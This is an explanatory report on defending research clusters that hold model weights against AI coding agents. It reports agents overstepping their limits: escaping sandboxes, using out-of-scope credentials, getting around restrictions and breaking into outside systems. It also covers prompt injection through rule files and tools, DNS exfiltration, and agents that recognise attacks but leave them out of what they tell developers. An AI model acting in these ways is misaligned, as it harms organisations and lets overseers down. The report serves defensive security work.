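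Researchers constantly bring outside material onto a cluster, including repositories, packages and datasets. An agent checking whether a library upgrade broke a training job will probably read the library's documentation, and anyone who can edit that documentation can add text to the model's input.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, measured how often such attacks work. They hid 314 malicious instructions in rule files, which hold a project's coding guidelines and which assistants load automatically. They then gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot ordinary tasks in five real codebases and recorded the commands the assistants ran. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The assistants searched for SSH keys and cloud credentials, created user accounts and changed login settings. An attacker didn't need to know how the machine was set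 up in advance. When one search for credentials was slow, the assistant narrowed it without further instructions.

Plug-ins give attackers another way in. Agents can load skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task, and connect to outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security firm Snyk of 3,984 skills from public registries, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, point out that a tool's description can contain hidden instructions, and that its publisher can change the tool after a customer has approved it. A cluster's administrators can prevent such changes by keeping their own reviewed copies of the tools.

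Filters that look for injected instructions perform much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 studies and compared published results for six filters. In the original reports, attackers succeeded less than 12% of the time against every filter, but their success rate rose to between 78% and 93% when they adjusted their text to each one. The review took these numbers from other papers, and its abstract and main text give different counts of the defences it covers, but the drop in performance is so large that errors of a few points would hardly matter.

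A more recent experiment found little effect from malicious project files. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) ran Claude Code and another agent, OpenCode, on 36 programming tasks with and without planted files that presented safety checks in code as bad engineering. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across agents or versions of the file. They ran each task only once in each condition, so they could not rule out a small effect.

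These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because the two experiments measured different harms. Liu and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, such as Claude Sonnet 4, and counted commands that the assistants ran. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, but checked only whether the code was secure. Neither experiment shows how often a current agent would run an attacker's commands on a cluster.

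The later study also found that developers can't rely on an agent to report an attack. In 18 sessions, the agent's reasoning described the planted file as an attack, but the final message to the developer mentioned the file in only four of them. Some of the agents that recognised the attack still wrote vulnerable code.

### Models that work past a restriction

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into production systems at Hugging Face, where they downloaded four private code repositories. The prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release, was responsible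 for much of this. Nobody had asked the models to do it. They were looking for material that would help them solve the test.

A coding assistant normally has its safeguards on, and its user isn't asking it to attack anything. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave its models the client and instructions that Codex customers get. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of what it had been under the simpler research instructions. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often an ordinary assistant would break out, but much better evidence that a capable model can defeat network isolation its developer believed was adequate.

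It also matters that this happened in a research environment. Developers run prototypes on their clusters before adding all the safeguards, and researchers may want to use the newest internal model as their assistant. A downloaded model with hidden behaviour would have the same access.

Anthropic has reported milder cases. *Anthropic's Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use (2026)*, published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

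- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages

Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed over the summer. Some of the cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

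The third kind of behaviour is the most relevant to a cluster that holds weights. An agent trying to reproduce a crash may find that it can't open the checkpoint, but that a token in an old script would give it access. If it treats the missing permission as another bug to fix, it will use the token.

In tests, Anthropic's newest models use credentials or files from outside their sandbox much less often than Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of test scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, so these rates don't measure how often the models break out of a properly built one.

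Models still look outside their sandboxes more often than one would expect from those numbers. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. The two sets of results are compatible if models that get out usually leave alone what they find there.

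A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would at work. In 43% of transcripts from a separate set of behavioural tests of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the document Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better recognition of tests, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

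Low rates can still produce regular incidents in a large department. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* also lists results from Anthropic's automated monitoring, which found that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. With the earlier assumption of 25 tasks a day and 20 requests per task, 1,000 researchers would generate

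1,000 × 25 × 20 = 500,000 responses a day.

At those upper limits, the department would see up to 50 circumvented restrictions and one unauthorised transfer every day. Most would probably be trivial, and the true rates may be far lower, but a security team can't assume that such incidents will never happen.

### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI had already paused many of its research workloads after the incident. Its technical report also announced lasting changes to its research infrastructure, some of them still in progress:

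- Research clusters may connect only to a tightly controlled set of outside destinations. High-risk workloads get no route to the internet, even through another service, apart from a controlled cache of web content.
- High-risk or untrusted code from models must run inside virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these workloads can still reach.
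- OpenAI's own models will regularly search the research environment for weaknesses.
- New sensors and tripwires watch for unusual behaviour on individual machines.
- Staff will get a tool that can stop all evaluations of a given type at once.

OpenAI also expanded its use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning along with its actions. OpenAI aims for the monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't confirm that the alarm is false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

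OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for. The next incident may look different, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what it is doing.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar change, the addition of a classifier that watches evaluations for escape attempts, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its records of recent evaluations and found several sandboxes that its staff had configured wrongly. Models had used these errors but had not compromised any outside system.

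### Two documented designs

Neither company has published the rules it applies to coding agents on its research clusters, but two public designs give more detail. USC CARC's design covers Claude Code and Codex on its shared clusters. Terok is an open-source prototype that Vyskočil and colleagues built at a German research centre, mainly for developers' own machines and servers.

| | USC CARC | Terok |
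|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | On the node, under the researcher's account | In a separate container for each task |
| Files | Rules block or question access to sensitive ones | The agent sees only what is in the container |
| Credentials | The client may not read private SSH keys and must ask before opening other credential files | A vault outside the container holds them |
| Network | Administrators have to add their own controls | The firewall blocks every destination that the user hasn't approved |
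| Human approval | For selected actions, such as submitting a job | For new destinations and finished code |
| Log | Every decision by the live check | Outbound connections |

USC CARC gives the agent broad abilities and controls how it uses them through three layers. The first is a file that explains how the cluster works and lists the directories the model should avoid. The second is a fixed list of actions that the client must refuse or ask about, and users can't loosen this list. The third is a script that inspects each command or file action before it runs. The script can block a command that would delete another group's data, even if the file permissions would allow it.

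USC CARC tested the script with hundreds of invented commands and then tried the agents in more than 60 realistic scenarios. These tests are good evidence that the script catches common mistakes, but weaker evidence that it would stop an agent trying to get around it. The script also doesn't cover clients that users install themselves.

Terok removes things from the agent's reach and lets it work freely with what remains. This is the safer approach for protecting weights, because leaving the checkpoint directory out of the container avoids the need for a rule that covers every command that could open it. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that got around a ban on the git command by doing the same work from a Python script. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in older versions of Cursor that let some commands run even when the list of permitted commands was empty.

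### A separate identity without access to weights

The first defence is to give the agent its own account. Administrators can then give it access to the project's code and logs but not to checkpoints, group storage or the researcher's SSH keys. The scheduler can limit how many GPUs the agent's jobs use, and the cluster's logs will show whether a person or an agent ran a command.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examined eleven real attacks on AI agents and found that at least six exploited permissions the agent didn't need. It also explains why the right permissions are hard to set. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's task changes with each request. A researcher whose agent is repeatedly denied access will ask for more, so an account that starts with few permissions may have many after a year.

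Each researcher's agent needs its own identity, and ideally each task should have its own too. If all agents share one account, an intruder who controls one agent can reach the work of every team. After an earlier security problem in July, OpenAI removed a credential that many of its research workloads had shared.

Giving the agent a separate account doesn't protect a researcher who runs code the agent wrote, since that code runs with the researcher's full permissions. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could succeed even when the assistant had no direct terminal access, because it put the harmful commands into source files that developers later ran themselves.

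The second defence is to leave the weight storage unmounted, so that it isn't connected to the machine or container where the agent works. The agent then can't copy, delete or send the weights. For the failed fine-tuning job, it would still have the log, the configuration and the training code, and it could probably reproduce many crashes using a tiny model with random weights.

Some faults appear only with the real weights, such as a damaged checkpoint or a model that becomes unstable late in training. For those, a researcher would have to run the agent's proposed fix and return the result to the agent. The separation fails if the agent's jobs run with the researcher's rights, because a job could then open storage that the agent's session can't reach. The scheduler therefore has to apply the agent's restrictions to every job the agent submits. The SL5 draft makes a similar division by confining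 AI-run experiments to environments outside the weight enclaves.

Anyone who hijacks the agent can still read the training code, which it needs for the repair.

### Short-lived credentials, containers and blocked egress

An agent needs some credentials, for instance to download code or submit a job. If each credential expires after an hour, a thief has little time to use it. Terok goes further by having a proxy add the real key to each approved request, as a gateway does, so the agent never holds the key.

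The agent can still misuse a key that it can't read, because the proxy will attach the key to harmful requests as well as useful ones. A short lifetime protects against theft better than against misuse. If a researcher's agents make 500 requests over a ten-hour day, a key that expires after an hour still covers about 50 of them, and a single request is enough to delete a repository. Each credential should therefore allow only the actions that the task needs.

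A container or virtual machine isolates the agent from the rest of the node. Containers on the same machine share its operating system kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is harder to escape, but uses more resources. Terok uses containers by default and offers small virtual machines as an experimental option. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for its riskiest code.

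Both depend on correct configuration, as Anthropic's search for faulty sandboxes showed. Vyskočil and colleagues assume that the container and the host machine work as intended, so Terok's guarantees don't cover an agent that can break out of a container. The container also can't protect anything inside it. An agent may still ruin the files it is working on by mistake, so the researcher will need a clean copy elsewhere.

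Blocking outbound connections is the main protection against an agent that has found something worth stealing. It also protects other organisations from the agent. Terok blocks every destination by default and keeps a separate list of exceptions for each task, so a website allowed for one task isn't automatically allowed for the next.

*GitLab's A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can (2026)* warns that an agent that takes over any service exempted from the network block also gains that service's connections. GitLab advises treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. A package mirror, for example, should be able to contact only the registries it copies from, and administrators should watch it for unusual traffic.

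An agent can leak data through small channels that are easy to miss. Claude Code once asked for approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it ran a common network-testing command without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how researchers used that command to leak secrets through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. A cluster's firewall therefore has to cover DNS lookups as well as web traffic. If the assistant uses an external model, the firewall also has to leave the connection to the provider open.

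### Human approval and command logs

Requiring researchers to approve every command would stop many mistakes, but few people could keep it up. At 500 actions a day and ten seconds per decision, approvals would take each researcher about 83 minutes a day, and ten seconds is too short to understand a complicated command. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to eventually choose "allow all" or look for a way around the prompts. Once this approval fatigue sets in, commands run without real review even though the organisation's policy still requires it.

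People can pay attention to a few important decisions. If only 1% of actions needed approval, the researcher would see five requests a day. USC CARC's choices are a sensible start. Its agents can edit files and run routine commands without asking, but they need approval to send code to a shared repository or submit a job. The researcher can check the job script, including how many machines it requests, before the agent submits it. A cluster that holds weights should also require approval for access to any checkpoint, and a second person could give it.

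Terok also lets the agent make any number of changes to a private copy of the repository without approval for each step. The researcher reviews the finished work before it enters the shared version. This interrupts the researcher less often, but Vyskočil and colleagues admit that the review isn't trivial, especially if the agent has tried to hide something. A researcher who approves a job script may also miss a harmful line in a file that the script calls.

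Another model can make some of these decisions. OpenAI's Codex has an optional mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July incident. Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, checks an agent's actions before they run. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested it alongside two simpler measures: describing the sandbox's rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. The measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%.

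At that best result, a model that reached outside in 30% of cases would do so in about 1%. Automated review takes little effort and none of the researcher's attention. But text that deceives the agent may also deceive the reviewing model, so the review works best in addition to the limits on files and network access.

The last defence is a log of every command, stored where the agent can't change it. Investigators can use the log to find out what an agent read or deleted and which jobs it started. But an entry showing that the agent ran a Python script doesn't show what the script did, so the log should also include a copy of each script and record the files and network connections the script opened.

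A department of 1,000 researchers could generate 500,000 log entries a day, too many for people to read, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. If it wrongly flagged one entry in 1,000, the security team would face 500 false alarms daily. Separate identities and narrow permissions make suspicious entries easier to identify, because if an agent never needs the checkpoint store, any attempt to open it is suspicious.

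Someone also has to act on the alarm. On 27 June 2026, eleven days before the models at OpenAI got out to the internet, a monitoring tool detected unusual scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run did not need to be stopped.
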